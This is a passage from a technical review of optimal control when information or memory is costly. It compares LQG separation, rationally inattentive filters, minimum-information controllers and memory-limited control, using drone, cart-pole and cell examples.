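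Each filter also corresponds to a wrong belief about the stability of the world, which the designer can calculate as D = Γ/(1 − β) − L. The first filter behaves as if displacements grew by 39 percent per step without control. The second behaves as if D were −0.14, so that without control a displacement shrank to 14 percent of its size and changed sign at each step.

At a price of 4 ln 2, or about 2.77, the second filter has a memory factor of exactly zero. The drone then achieves the lowest total cost by acting on its latest reading alone, although remembering earlier readings would improve control if information were free.

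### A lossy belief that is still Markov

Neither of these filters has a Markov belief, and Olivos Castillo and colleagues give this as their reason for not using the standard LQG controller. If they are right, a lossy agent whose belief is still Markov should be able to use the regulator's gain.

The noise-adding drone is such an agent. At a price of 4, it adds independent noise of variance 1.56 to each reading, raising the total noise variance from 2 to 3.56, and runs an exact Kalman filter on the result. The filter uses the correct values of the total noise variance, D and Q. Its estimate is therefore the true average of the state given every noisy reading the drone has kept, so the drone's belief is Markov. The belief is also lossy, because the added noise destroys information.

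| Drone at a price of 4 | Added noise variance | Observation weight β | Memory factor Γ | Markov belief | Control gain L | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on memory | 0 | 0.32 | 0.66 | No | −0.433 | 6.61 |
| Relies on new readings | 0 | 0.57 | −0.24 | No | −0.433 | 6.61 |
| Adds noise, filters exactly | 1.56 | 0.41 | 0.34 | Yes | −0.433 | 6.61 |

The Markov property makes no difference to the gain or the cost. A drone can also add less than 1.56 of noise and produce the rest of the error by weighting its readings wrongly, again in two ways. All of these designs cost 6.61. They form a single curve, with the drone that adds the full 1.56 in the middle and the two noise-free filters at the ends.

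Tanaka and colleagues found that when newly gained information is penalized, the optimal design adds noise and then filters exactly. Under this penalty, the drone's control gain stays at −0.333 however lossy the filter becomes. With a penalty of 4 per newly gained bit, the filter is lossy but the gain doesn't change, whereas with a penalty of 1 per bit of total information, the filter is exact but the gain does change. Lossiness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the gain to change. The gain changes because the drone's actions can affect the penalized quantity, which for total information includes the spread of the state.

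The optimal control gain can change even when the filter stays exact. The 2024 objective also penalises the information that each raw observation carries about the state, which is ½ log₂((V + Σ + R)/R) bits. If this were the only information penalty, the exact filter would remain optimal, because a larger error variance increases the state variance and so makes each observation more informative. With a penalty of 1 per bit, the drone's control gain would still move from −0.333 to −0.353.

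The drone's actions change how widely the state varies, and therefore how many bits an estimate of a given accuracy contains. They don't change its error variance, so this is not the dual effect described earlier, in which actions influence how uncertain the agent will later be. The noise-adding drone keeps one form of separation, because it still uses its information only through ŝ, but it loses certainty equivalence and the independence of the two designs.

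### Earlier scalar solutions

*Rationally inattentive control of Markov processes* (Shafieepoorfard, Raginsky and Meyn, 2015) reached the joint optimum in a different way. It developed a general theory of control under a limit on the mutual information between the state and the signal the controller receives, and used a scalar LQG problem as an example. The designer may choose any signal within the limit, and the controller acts only on the latest signal.

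They proposed two control laws. Both apply a gain to a noisy measurement of the state, with just enough noise to meet the limit. One uses the standard regulator's gain, as Sims had suggested on heuristic grounds. The other takes its gain from a modified Riccati equation that contains the limit. For the running example, with a limit of I bits, this equation is

1 = (1 − 2^(−2I)) P² / (6 + P), with L = −P/(6 + P)

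At a limit of 0.505 bit, the solution is P = 4.585 and L = −0.433. This is the same gain as before, and P equals the state and effort cost. The standard gain gives a cost of 4.775 at the same limit, about 4 percent more. The theorem assumes D is below 1, but the calculation also works at D = 1.

A controller without memory can match the filters above because the cost depends only on how the current state and action vary together. With an accurate enough sensor, the controller can produce any such relationship that a filter could. In the running example, the sensor limits the drone only when the price is below 2.77. Above that price, even a drone without memory can reach the optimum by adding noise to its readings.

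Shafieepoorfard and colleagues report from simulations that the modified gain is better when the limit is tight and the standard gain when it is loose. Fox and Tishby (2016) disagree in *Minimum-Information LQG Control Part I*. They solved the problem for memoryless controllers with noisy sensors and several state components, where the forward and backward recursions are coupled. In the scalar, fully observed case, their solution reduces to the law with the modified gain, which they say implies that the other law is never optimal.

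The running example supports Fox and Tishby. For a fixed limit, the state variance is V/(1 − 2^(−2I)), so the state and effort cost is

V [6L² + 1/(1 − 2^(−2I))]

This is the cost of an ordinary regulator with a state weight above 1, and the standard gain does not minimise it at any finite limit above zero. But when the limit is loose, the two laws perform almost equally well. Their costs are 3.119 and 3.120 at 2 bits and differ by less than 0.0001 at 3 bits, so a small numerical error could have reversed their order in the simulations.

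Another result seems to show the opposite effect. *On Policy Stochasticity in Mutual Information Optimal Control of Linear Systems* (Enami and Kashima, 2025) studies an agent that sees the state exactly and is penalized for the mutual information between the state and its action. One motive is privacy, since mutual information measures how much an eavesdropper who sees the action learns about the state. The agent's response to the state is deliberately random. For a given overall distribution of actions, its average response is that of the ordinary regulator with a larger weight on effort, which makes control weaker rather than firmer.

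The two results agree once both gains refer to the same quantity. At a price of 4, the variance of the action is 0.276, and Enami and Kashima's formula raises the effort weight from 6 to 16.4, which gives a gain of −0.218 on the true state. The drone's gain of −0.433 applies to its estimate, which on average is only 0.504 times the true displacement, so its average response to the true displacement is also −0.218. With free information, that response is −0.214. Comparing actions with true positions would therefore show almost no change, although the drone responds more strongly to its estimate when information has a price. In Enami and Kashima's problem, too, the price changes the gain, even though the agent sees the state perfectly and has no filter to degrade.

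### What remains of the Markov argument

Olivos Castillo and colleagues are still right about the method, because a designer cannot treat a wrongly weighted estimate as the state and has to track the state and the action together. Their algorithm also finds the best linear-Gaussian controller for this drone at a price of 4, with a total cost of 6.61.

The loss of the Markov property can also change the best control gain by itself when the designer must use a particular faulty filter. With free information, the filter with a gain of 0.25 worked best with a control gain of about −0.69, but this was mostly because its estimates were too small. With the scale corrected, the best control gain is −0.32 for that filter and −0.34 for the filter with a gain of 0.75. The regulator's gain is −0.33, so the remaining effect is small, can go in either direction, and cannot account for a shift to −0.433.

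The paper's explanation of the exact regime, that firmer control reduces the resources needed to form beliefs, is therefore enough to explain the lossy regime too. This conclusion rests on calculations for one scalar system, in which the action and the estimate carry the same information and the error variance does not depend on the actions. If the state has more components than the action, the action and the estimate may not carry the same information, and if the dynamics are nonlinear, the error variance may also depend on the actions. The Markov property could then affect the control gain in ways that this example cannot show.

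## How do jointly optimal strategies behave in larger and nonlinear systems?

When a penalty on total information makes lossy inference worthwhile, two noise-free filters tie for the lowest cost in the one-dimensional drone problem. With two or more actions, infinitely many strategies tie, forming a continuous family. They have the same average cost in the linear model but differ in the movements they produce and in their robustness to model errors.

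### Why lossy strategies form a family

The long-run cost depends only on Z, the covariance matrix of the state and action at the same moment, and not on how one action relates to the next. Two controllers can therefore have equal costs and still produce quite different movements. Olivos-Castillo and colleagues found all controllers that share a given Z by solving the Lyapunov equation backward, from Z to the matrices G and H in the rule a(t) = G a(t−1) + H o(t).

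Let X be the covariance between the action and the present state, and let Y = X Dᵀ + Z_a Eᵀ be the covariance between the action and the next state. The equation then splits into three parts. The part for the state's own covariance contains neither G nor H. The part for X determines H once G is known:

H = (X − G Y) Z_s⁻¹

The third part, slightly rearranged here, concerns the noise in the action, meaning the component that the true state does not explain:

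U_new = G U_old Gᵀ + H R Hᵀ

U_new = Z_a − X Z_s⁻¹ Xᵀ is the covariance of that component in the new action, and U_old = Z_a − Y Z_s⁻¹ Yᵀ is the covariance of the component of the previous action that the new state does not explain. The first term on the right is noise carried over from the previous action, and the second is new sensor noise. Z determines the total, but the controller can divide it between the two terms in different ways. In the running example at a price of 4, 73 percent of the noise is carried over in the filter that relies on memory, compared with 10 percent in the filter that relies on new readings.

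Substituting H leaves a quadratic equation for G:

(G − G₀) B (G − G₀)ᵀ = Δ

where

- F = Z_s⁻¹ R Z_s⁻¹
- B = U_old + Y F Yᵀ
- G₀ = X F Yᵀ B⁻¹
- Δ = U_new − X F Xᵀ + G₀ B G₀ᵀ

All four depend only on Z and the true system. The solutions are

G = G₀ + Δ^½ T B^−½

where T is any rotation or reflection. Since T Tᵀ = I, T drops out of the quadratic equation, and every choice of T gives the same Z and therefore the same cost.

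Δ is the noise that the controller could have avoided by combining its previous action and the new reading optimally. In the running example at a price of 4, the drone's error variance is 1.45 after each step. An exact update from that level would reduce it to 1.10, and because the drone forgoes this improvement, it has some freedom in how it filters. When inference is exact, Δ is zero, so the term containing T vanishes and G₀ is the only solution.

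With m actions and avoidable noise in every component of the action, the family has m(m − 1)/2 free angles, which means none for one action, one for two and three for three. With one action, T can only be 1 or −1, which gives the two filters of the running example. Olivos-Castillo and colleagues state their equation with the condition that the sensor noise R is at least as large as the state covariance. The arrangement above does not require this condition, and the running example has two solutions even though its state variance of 2.93 exceeds its noise variance of 2.

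### From sceptical to credulous

Suppose the drone can move in two directions, each following the running example, and uses the design for a price of 4 in both. The formula then reduces to G = 0.21 I + 0.45 T, where I is the identity matrix. Here are the results when T is a rotation.

| Rotation angle | Share of action noise inherited from the previous action | Correlation of successive actions | Mean squared change in action | Total cost |
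|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 73% | 0.84 | 0.18 | 13.21 |
| 60° | 57% | 0.65 | 0.39 | 13.21 |
| 90° | 41% | 0.46 | 0.60 | 13.21 |
| 120° | 26% | 0.27 | 0.81 | 13.21 |
| 180° | 10% | 0.08 | 1.02 | 13.21 |

These are direct calculations. At 0° the drone relies on memory in both directions, and at 180° it relies on new readings in both. At angles in between, the controller mixes the two directions, even though they are physically independent. At 90°, a push to the east carries over mainly as a push to the north one step later. A reflection can instead make the drone rely on memory in one direction and on new readings in the other.

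Olivos-Castillo and colleagues found the same two extremes when they plotted the family for a task with two state components and two actions. At one extreme, which they call sceptical inference with serene control, the agent gives its predictions more weight than its observations and corrects large deviations gradually. At the other, credulous inference with reactive control, the agent gives more weight to new observations and keeps reversing direction to correct its errors.

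They interpret each member as exact inference in a distorted world. The sceptical agent assumes a volatile world with little random disturbance, and the credulous agent assumes a world with strong random disturbances and stable oscillations. The 2024 version was less consistent, since in one place it described the sceptical agent as interpreting disturbances as oscillations.

In the running example, only the credulous filter fits this interpretation. Its observation weight of 0.57 makes it exactly the Kalman filter for a world in which D is −0.14 and the gusts have a variance of 2.67. The sceptical filter has an observation weight of 0.32 and behaves as if D were 1.39. But with D that large, estimation errors grow and need constant correction, so a Kalman filter would give each reading a weight of at least 0.48 even in a world without gusts. No gust variance or sensor noise can therefore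 make D = 1.39 consistent with the sceptical filter. A consistent model exists if the agent also underestimates its actuator, for instance with D = 1.1, an actuator strength of 0.32 and a gust variance of 0.16. The published method rules this out because it keeps the actuator strength at its true value.

### Which directions deserve attention

An agent controlling several directions can also choose how to divide its bits among them. Olivos Castillo and colleagues tested this in the 2024 version with a point in three-dimensional space. One direction was volatile, one was nearly stable and one was completely stable, and the ratio of disturbance variance to sensor noise was the same in all three. The agent ignored the observations from the stable direction and kept optimal estimates in the volatile one. They report this result only as a plot.

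Three versions of the running example show the same pattern. They differ only in D, and the price is 4 per bit in each. The table gives the best design for each direction taken separately.

| D | Error variance with the full Kalman filter | Error variance chosen | Control gain L | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 1.33 | no action | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.45 | −0.43 | 0.51 bit |
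| 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | −0.94 | 0.99 bit |

In the first direction, a displacement halves by itself at each step. Observing and correcting it would help so little that the drone should do neither when the penalty on information is above about 0.11 per bit. In the third direction, an uncorrected error grows by half at each step, so the drone keeps the full Kalman filter. At this penalty, allowing a larger error would make it do much worse. Since the sensor is equally good in all three directions, an agent that weighed readings by reliability alone would miss most of this difference.

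Olivos-Castillo and colleagues relate the pattern to the principle of minimal intervention, that a controller should correct only the deviations that worsen its objective. When information is penalized, the agent can also do less inference in directions where errors do little harm.

### Balancing a pole

The first nonlinear test is cart-pole, in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent receives a noisy reading of each, with more noise in the two velocities, and controls only the cart's acceleration. In the 2025 revision, Olivos-Castillo and colleagues linearised the dynamics around the upright position, computed the strategies for the linear model, and ran them on the original nonlinear system.

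The 2024 version gives the settings of an earlier cart-pole test. The pole has a mass of 1 and a length of 2, the cart has a mass of 5, and gravity is 10. The disturbance covariance is the identity matrix, and the sensor noise variances are 0.05 for position and angle and 0.3 for the two velocities. The cost weights are 10 for angle and angular velocity, 0.0001 for the cart's position and velocity, and 0.1 for the action. Each bit of information adds 500 to the cost. If the angle is measured in radians, that equals the penalty for a lean of about 7 radians, which is more than a full turn, so the test penalizes information very heavily. The agent must still observe, because the pole is unstable and would otherwise fall.

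With one action, the family has two strategies, one sceptical and one credulous. The sceptical strategy adjusts the cart's acceleration smoothly, while the credulous one changes direction rapidly. They follow different paths from the starting position, but both bring the pole upright and keep it there. Once the system has settled, their state, action and inference costs are statistically indistinguishable. The action costs are equal despite the difference in movement because the objective penalises the size of each action, not the change from one action to the next. A designer concerned about gear wear would have to penalise those changes too or choose the sceptical strategy.

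In the 2024 test, the frugal agents also kept the state closer to its target than the standard LQG controller did, most noticeably in the cart's position. This happened even though position has almost no weight in the state cost, because the penalty on total information acts as an extra weight on displacement, as it did in the one-dimensional drone.

### Hovering in a plane

The second test is the drone with two propellers, which moves in a vertical plane and has to hover despite gravity and gusts. The agent receives noisy readings of all six state components, with the most noise in the velocities, and sets the thrust of each propeller. Two actions leave one free angle, so infinitely many strategies perform equally well. Olivos-Castillo and colleagues compared three of them with an agent whose objective does not penalize information.

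| Strategy | Movement before settling | Control actions |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous and reactive | Close to the unconstrained agent | Frantic corrections, which may wear out the actuators |
| Sceptical and serene | Far from the unconstrained agent | Smooth and gradual |
| Sceptical with gentle oscillations | Close to the unconstrained agent | Smooth and oscillating |

All three reached an equilibrium near the target. In simulations of the linear model, the whole family performed equally well, as the derivation requires. In simulations of the nonlinear drone, the costs differed, and the sceptical and serene strategies performed poorly.

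A separate analysis of robustness gave a similar ranking. Olivos-Castillo and colleagues slightly varied the drone's mass and arm length, which determine how strongly it responds to its motors, and calculated how steeply the expected cost changes in the worst direction. The sceptical and serene combination was very sensitive to errors in these parameters, but a slight modification that added oscillations made it the most robust member of the family. The published results are curves with no table of costs, so readers can see the ranking but cannot calculate precisely how much choosing the wrong member would increase the expected cost.

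A designer could treat the free angle as a second design choice, first minimising the original cost and then moving along the family to find a strategy that also tolerates modelling errors or puts less strain on the motors. In the linear model, moving along the family does not change this cost, and the designer can recover the family from a single solution using matrix algebra, without another search. Olivos-Castillo and colleagues suggest that the same freedom could help an agent replan quickly when a new constraint appears, but they have not tested this.

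The ranking may not carry over to other machines. In the running example, the sceptical filter is more robust than the credulous one to two modelling errors. If the drone is 25 percent heavier than its model assumes, each push produces only 0.8 of the expected displacement. At the settings for a price of 4, its state and effort cost then rises from 4.58 to 5.10 with the sceptical filter and to 5.26 with the credulous one. If displacements instead grow unexpectedly by 10 percent per step, the costs are 6.83 and 7.79 respectively.

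One likely reason for the difference is that the planar drone has to tilt before it can move sideways. Its thrust changes the rate of tilt, then the tilt, then the horizontal velocity, and finally the position. A controller that reacts slowly adds more delay. In the running example, each push moves the drone at the next step.

### What the linear approximation leaves out

Both tests are evidence that strategies computed on a linear model can work on a nonlinear system, as long as the system stays close to the target. For the drone, the linear model assumes that sideways acceleration is proportional to tilt and that tilting costs no lift. At a tilt of 10 degrees, the first assumption is wrong by about 0.5 percent and the second by 1.5 percent. At 45 degrees, the model overstates the sideways acceleration by 11 percent, and the drone has lost 29 percent of its lift. A strong gust can therefore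 push the drone into a region where no member of the family is optimal.

The frugal rule also keeps only its previous action from step to step, which for the planar drone means two numbers instead of a Kalman filter's six. If the unconstrained agent it is compared with is the standard LQG controller, as in the 2024 cart-pole test, part of the difference between them could come from this smaller memory rather than from the penalty on information. Running the frugal search with the penalty set to zero would separate the two effects.

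The method also relies on exact knowledge of slowly changing conditions. It assumes that the noise does not depend on the action or the state, so a hard push is as precise as a gentle one, and that the agent's own computations add no noise. The observations are linear and have at most six components, whereas a camera image has far more and depends nonlinearly on the state. A walking robot's dynamics also change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground. For problems beyond these assumptions, Olivos-Castillo and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its strategy by trial and error. They expect the same principles to hold, but they expect it to be impossible to derive the whole family of optimal strategies analytically.

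Another limitation is that the agent never uses its confidence to decide anything. In a stationary linear system, two fixed matrices are enough to determine every action. Olivos Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that the problem can be solved this way without representing uncertainty, and that a probabilistic belief is mainly useful when conditions change. For example, a drone that flies in and out of fog should rely less on its camera in the fog, so it has to track how reliable its readings are. As a next test, they propose an environment with a changing signal-to-noise ratio, in which the agent would also be penalized for the information it keeps about those conditions.

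## What replaces the two Riccati equations when memory is small, noisy or costly?

The frugal controller for the cart and pole carries only one number from step to step. In practice, engineers often want small controllers because an LQG controller has as many internal numbers as the model of the system it controls, which can be hundreds for a flexible structure such as a satellite boom. When memory is too small, too noisy or too costly to hold the exact belief, a designer can no longer solve the regulator's equation and the filter's equation separately.

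Three lines of research replace the two equations with larger, coupled sets, and all three correct the regulator's equation in the same way. That equation has the form

P = C_s + DᵀPD − Θ

where Θ is the matrix that weights estimation errors in the cost of an LQG controller. Subtracting Θ accounts for what a controller saves by acting when it knows the state exactly. A controller that knows less saves less, so the designer has to add part of Θ back.

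### A controller smaller than its system

Hyland and Bernstein (1984), in *The optimal projection equations for fixed-order dynamic compensation*, derived conditions for the best controller with a fixed number of internal numbers. They obtained four matrix equations, two of them modified Riccati equations and two modified Lyapunov equations. They worked in continuous time, where D gives the rate at which the state changes by itself, L = −C_a⁻¹EᵀP and Θ = LᵀC_aL. In the notation used so far, the modified Riccati equations are

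0 = C_s + DᵀP + PD − Θ + (I − τ)ᵀ Θ (I − τ)

0 = Q + DΣ + ΣDᵀ − W + (I − τ) W (I − τ)ᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and W = ΣR⁻¹Σ is the uncertainty that the readings remove. Without their last terms, these are the ordinary equations for the regulator and the filter.

The matrix τ is a projection, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. It gives what remains of the state after the controller compresses it into a few numbers and expands them back into a full estimate. Suppose a drone's state is its position and velocity, and its controller stores only the position plus twice the velocity. The controller expands a stored value of 5 into a position of 3 and a velocity of 1. A drone at position 5 with no velocity also has a stored value of 5, so the controller cannot distinguish the two states. For the state (5, 0), τ gives (3, 1), and I − τ gives the remainder (2, −1),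 which the memory cannot represent. The projection is oblique because the combination the controller stores generally differs from the direction in which it expands the stored number.

The Lyapunov equations determine those two directions:

0 = (D + EL) V + V (D + EL)ᵀ + W − (I − τ) W (I − τ)ᵀ

0 = (D − ΣR⁻¹)ᵀ Λ + Λ (D − ΣR⁻¹) + Θ − (I − τ)ᵀ Θ (I − τ)

V is the covariance of the estimate that the memory supports and sets the directions for expanding the stored numbers. Λ measures how much errors in the memory add to the cost and determines which combinations are worth storing. The rank of each matrix must equal the number of stored numbers.

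Because τ appears in all four equations, changing the weight on effort alters what the controller stores, and changing the sensor noise alters the control gain. If the controller stores as many numbers as the state has components, τ is the identity, the extra terms vanish, and the two Riccati equations separate again. The four equations are only first-order conditions, so they can have several solutions, some of them only locally optimal, and the designer has to compare their objective values.

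The running example has one state component, so a smaller controller has no memory and must compute each action from the latest reading alone, a = H o. Direct calculation shows that the best value of H is −0.212, which gives a cost of 4.19, 5 percent above the full LQG controller's 4.00.

This action is still a gain times an estimate. Without memory, the best estimate of the displacement is K o, where K = Z_s/(Z_s + R) and Z_s is the state variance. With the regulator's gain of −0.333, the state variance is 3.00, the error variance is 1.20 and the cost is 4.20. The best gain is −0.359, which lowers the state variance to 2.88 and the error variance to 1.18, though the cost falls by only 0.01. Firmer control helps because a drone without memory has to interpret each reading using its knowledge of how widely it usually wanders, and firmer control narrows that range. Its actions therefore affect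 its estimation error, so separation fails even though information is free.

### A limited channel from sensor to action

Fox and Tishby study this memoryless problem with a controller that sends each reading to the actuator through a limited channel, and they penalize the mutual information between the reading and the action. A digital channel generally carries less of this information than its bit rate allows, because the controller must act before it can collect a long block of readings and encode them together. A channel with Gaussian noise and limited transmission power can reach its full capacity without such blocks, provided that its noise matches the task.

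The best linear controller works in three stages. It forms the estimate K o, blurs it by shrinking it and adding noise, and multiplies the result by the control gain L. Let V_o be the covariance of the estimate before blurring, V its covariance afterwards, and κ = C_b/(2 ln 2), as in the scalar example. The forward equations track how widely the state varies:

- Z_s = (D + EL) V (D + EL)ᵀ + D (Z_s − V) Dᵀ + Q
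- K = Z_s (Z_s + R)⁻¹
- V_o = K Z_s

The backward equations track future costs:

- P = C_s + DᵀPD − M
- L = −(C_a + EᵀPE)⁻¹ EᵀPD
- Θ = Lᵀ (C_a + EᵀPE) L
- M = κ [Y − (I − K)ᵀ Y (I − K)], with Y = (V_o − V)⁻¹ − V_o⁻¹

Y is the signal-to-noise ratio of the blurred estimate. The recursions meet in two places. The control gain L, from the backward equations, affects how widely the state varies. The matrices K, V_o and V, from the forward side, enter M and so affect the control gain. When information is free, κY becomes Θ, and the backward equation turns into

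P = C_s + DᵀPD − Θ + (I − K)ᵀ Θ (I − K)

This is the same correction as Hyland and Bernstein's, with K in place of the projection.

The formula for M above differs from the one Fox and Tishby published, M = κ KᵀYK. The two agree when the sensor is exact and K = I, but with a noisy sensor, the published formula omits K's dependence on the state variance. For the memoryless drone with free information, the published formula leads to a control gain of −0.52 and a cost of 4.50. The corrected formula gives −0.359 and 4.19, as does a direct search over H.

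The remaining unknown is V, which determines how much information to let through. Fox and Tishby find it from the eigenvalues λ of the matrix V_o^½ Θ V_o^½. Each eigenvalue belongs to one mode, an independent combination of what the readings reveal. The eigenvalue measures how much the cost would fall if the controller could use that mode without blurring. The controller keeps a fraction 1 − κ/λ of the mode's variance if λ is above κ, and ignores the mode otherwise. If λ = 4κ, for example, the controller keeps three quarters of the variance and uses one bit per step for that mode.

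As the penalty on memory rises, the controller therefore drops its weakest modes one at a time. The penalty determines the controller's size, which Hyland and Bernstein's designer has to fix in advance. The eigenvalues also depend on the penalty, because dropping one mode changes how much the state varies and how valuable the other modes are.

For a drone whose displacement halves by itself at each step (D = 0.5), the single mode switches off at a price of about 0.045 per bit about the reading, compared with 0.11 per bit about the state. A reading also contains sensor noise, so a bit about it is worth less than a bit about the state. In the running example, D is 1 and the drone would drift away without control, so the mode never switches off. The next table gives direct calculations for this case.

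| Price per bit | Control gain L | Bits per step | State and effort cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.36 | unlimited | 4.19 | 4.19 |
| 1 | −0.39 | 1.06 | 4.77 | 5.83 |
| 4 | −0.45 | 0.53 | 5.85 | 7.96 |

Fox and Tishby solve the equations by repeating the forward step, the backward step and the choice of modes until nothing changes. Each step needs only matrix algebra and an eigenvalue decomposition, with no semidefinite program. But the problem has many local optima, and the iteration can stop at a poor one. Fox and Tishby also consider only linear controllers, although Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 that a nonlinear controller can do better when memory is limited.

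### When separation returns

Fox and Tishby identify two conditions, each sufficient to restore separation. In the first, the controller sees the whole state exactly and information carries no penalty. Then K = I and M = Θ, so the backward equation is the ordinary regulator's equation. In the second, sensing is limited but memory is unlimited. Tanaka and colleagues studied this case and found that the control gain kept its usual value however heavily each new bit was penalized.

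Unlimited memory here also means that using memory carries no penalty. The frugal drone was penalized for the information it stored, so its control gain changed even while its filter was still exact.

### Treating memory as part of the world

*Minimum-Information LQG Control Part II* (Fox and Tishby, 2016) reduces the problem of a controller with memory to the memoryless case by treating the memory as part of the world. Reading the memory is then like using another sensor, and writing to it is like using another actuator. The enlarged state consists of s and the stored numbers, the enlarged observation consists of o and the stored numbers, and the enlarged action consists of a and the numbers to store next. The memory has no noise, and writing to it adds nothing to the state and effort cost. The remaining controller has no memory, so the earlier equations apply to the enlarged matrices.

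The penalty now applies to all the information the new memory receives from the old memory and the new reading. This total is the bits carried over from the past plus the newly gained bits. Tanaka and colleagues count only the newly gained bits, and in their optimal design the carried-over part is infinite.

Fox and Tishby prove that the controller never needs to store more numbers than the state has components. It can always store its best estimate of the state, which it combines with a new reading using a Kalman gain. The solution therefore still contains a Kalman filter, but the designer has to find the filter's error variance and the control gain together.

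Fox and Tishby's numerical example has two masses of 5 and about 3.9 kilograms, joined by springs and dampers. The state consists of the two positions and two velocities. The controller measures both positions and pushes on both masses. To shorten the computation, they raise the price gradually and start each solution from the previous one.

As the price falls from a very high value, the controller with memory adds its four modes one at a time, while the memoryless controller can use at most two. Two of the four additions depend on memory, and the state and effort cost drops abruptly at each of them. Near such a point, a one-mode controller and a two-mode controller both satisfy the equations, and a small change in price changes which one is better. Fox and Tishby also found that a controller with few modes and very little information comes close to the lowest possible cost. Part II uses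 the same published formula for M, so its exact costs may need correcting.

### Memory that is noisy and costly to change

Living cells store information in small numbers of molecules, so their memories fluctuate at random and take energy to change. In *Memory-Limited Partially Observable Stochastic Control and its Mean-Field Control Approach*, Tottori and Kobayashi (2022) model such a memory directly instead of counting bits. Over a short time, the memory m changes by a multiple of the incoming reading, by random noise, and by a memory action u. The objective includes a penalty of C_m u² for the memory action and C_a a² for an ordinary action a. The controller must choose both actions using only m.

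To derive the best control law, let x = (s, m) be the state and the memory together, and let D, E, C_s and C_a stand for the enlarged matrices that cover both. Suppose the future cost is xᵀΠx. A controller that saw x would take the action Lx, with L = −C_a⁻¹EᵀΠ. The real controller knows only the average of x given m, which is a linear function Kx that depends on m alone, so it takes the action LKx. Its action therefore differs from the ideal one by L(I − K)x. Completing the square, as in the proof of separation, gives the cost of this difference and leads to

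−dΠ/dt = C_s + DᵀΠ + ΠD − Θ + (I − K)ᵀ Θ (I − K)

Tottori and Kobayashi call this the partially observable Riccati equation. The extra term is a weight times the squared gap between the true state and the best estimate of it from the memory. The future cost is therefore higher when the memory is misleading, and the controller can reduce that cost by using both of its actions to make the memory more informative. Without the extra term, every entry of Π that involves the memory would be zero, and the controller would never adjust its memory.

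The equation for Π runs backward from the end of the task, but K depends on the covariance of the state and memory, which runs forward from the start and depends on Π. Tottori and Kobayashi solve the two with a forward-backward sweep:

1. Guess a control law and calculate the covariance forward in time.
2. Calculate Π backward, using the stored covariance to find K and the best actions at each moment.
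3. Calculate the covariance forward again, using the stored Π and updating the actions.
4. Repeat the backward and forward passes until the cost stops changing.

*Pontryagin's Minimum Principle and Forward-Backward Sweep Method* (2022) gives the general algorithm for nonlinear problems, where a full probability distribution replaces the covariance and a general cost function replaces Π. Tottori and Kobayashi report that the forward-backward sweeps are guaranteed to converge here because the forward and backward equations affect each other only through the control law. In related problems with many interacting agents, the sweeps may never converge. Even when convergence is guaranteed, the result can be a local optimum.

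They tested the equation on an unstable scalar system in which D, the actuator strength, all the noise intensities and all the cost weights equal 1, and the memory has no noise of its own. In 100 simulated runs over 10 time units, the new control law kept the state and memory stable. When they replaced Π with the solution of the ordinary Riccati equation, both became unstable and the cost diverged.

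That is a weak baseline, however. The ordinary solution puts no weight on the memory, so the memory adds up every reading, and no linear response to such a memory can stabilize this system. A fairer comparison is a standard LQG controller that stores a rescaled Kalman estimate and whose memory actions count toward its cost. By direct calculation, its long-run cost is 21.7 per unit of time, compared with 21.3 for the best controller of this form. Joint design therefore lowers the cost by about 1.5 percent in this example.

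The advantage may be larger outside the linear-quadratic case. Tottori and Kobayashi also simulated an agent that has to pass between two obstacles and finish near a target. A controller based on a local LQG approximation did not account for the obstacles and drove the agent into them, while their method steered it between them.

### Abrupt switches in the use of memory

A memory may not improve estimates enough to justify the resources it uses. Tottori and Kobayashi (2024), in *Resource Limitations induce Phase Transitions in Biological Information Processing*, studied this tradeoff in a simple model of a cell that estimates a changing quantity, such as the concentration of a chemical. The quantity drifts back toward zero while noise of intensity Q disturbs it. At each moment, the cell combines a reading with error variance R and a memory with noise of intensity F into an estimate. The model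 penalizes the cell by C_s times the squared estimation error plus C_m times the squared memory action.

As the sensor gets worse or the memory more reliable, the best strategy jumps from ignoring memory to using it substantially. The frugal drone's filter, by contrast, changed continuously at the price where inference became lossy. Tottori and Kobayashi (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Resource-Induced Phase Transitions in Estimation Strategies*, traced the jump to two choices that the cell has to make together. Its memory action has the form u = φ o − k m, where φ sets how strongly it writes new readings into memory and k how quickly it erases old content. From their equations, the average cost of the memory actions is

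C_m [φ² (R + Q/(2(k + 1))) + k F/2]

When φ and k are both small, the benefit of memory is proportional to φ²k, which is much smaller than this cost. The cell benefits only if it both writes to its memory and suppresses the noise that accumulates there. Small steps away from a memoryless strategy therefore always make things worse, even when a large step would help. Tottori and Kobayashi suggest that memory might have evolved in leaps because a small mutation would bring no advantage.

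Only two ratios determine which strategy is best. One is R/Q, the sensor noise relative to the disturbances. The other is C_s Q/(C_m F), which is high when accuracy is valuable and memory is cheap and reliable. In Tottori and Kobayashi's notation, these are E/D and QD/MF. Writing ν for the noise ratio and μ for the resource ratio, they prove that a solution with memory can exist only if

2ν²μ ≥ (1 + 2ν)² (1 + 4ν)

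For small ν the left side is too small, and for large ν the right side grows faster, so the condition can hold only in between. It can't hold for any ν if μ is below about 22. Even when a solution exists, it is worth using only if its cost is lower than the cost without memory. The next table gives the value of μ at which that happens, found by minimizing the cost directly.

| Noise ratio R/Q | Resource ratio above which memory pays |
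|---|---|
| 0.1 | 262 |
| 0.25 | 89 |
| 1 | 45 |
| 3 | 57 |
| 10 | 120 |

At a resource ratio of 100, for example, memory is worthwhile only when R/Q is between about 0.22 and 7.8. With a very good sensor, the latest reading is enough. At R/Q = 1, crossing the threshold reduces the variance of the estimation error by 11 percent in a single jump.

The strategy becomes memoryless again when the sensor is very poor, but this result depends on how the model penalizes memory. Tottori and Kobayashi explain it by saying that memory control becomes ineffective. In their equations, however, sensor noise makes the memory action fluctuate, and these fluctuations increase the quadratic penalty, as the term φ²R in the cost formula shows. The noise does not make the memory itself less accurate, because independent errors at successive moments average out. Under a different penalty, a cell might keep using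 its memory.

### Evidence from people

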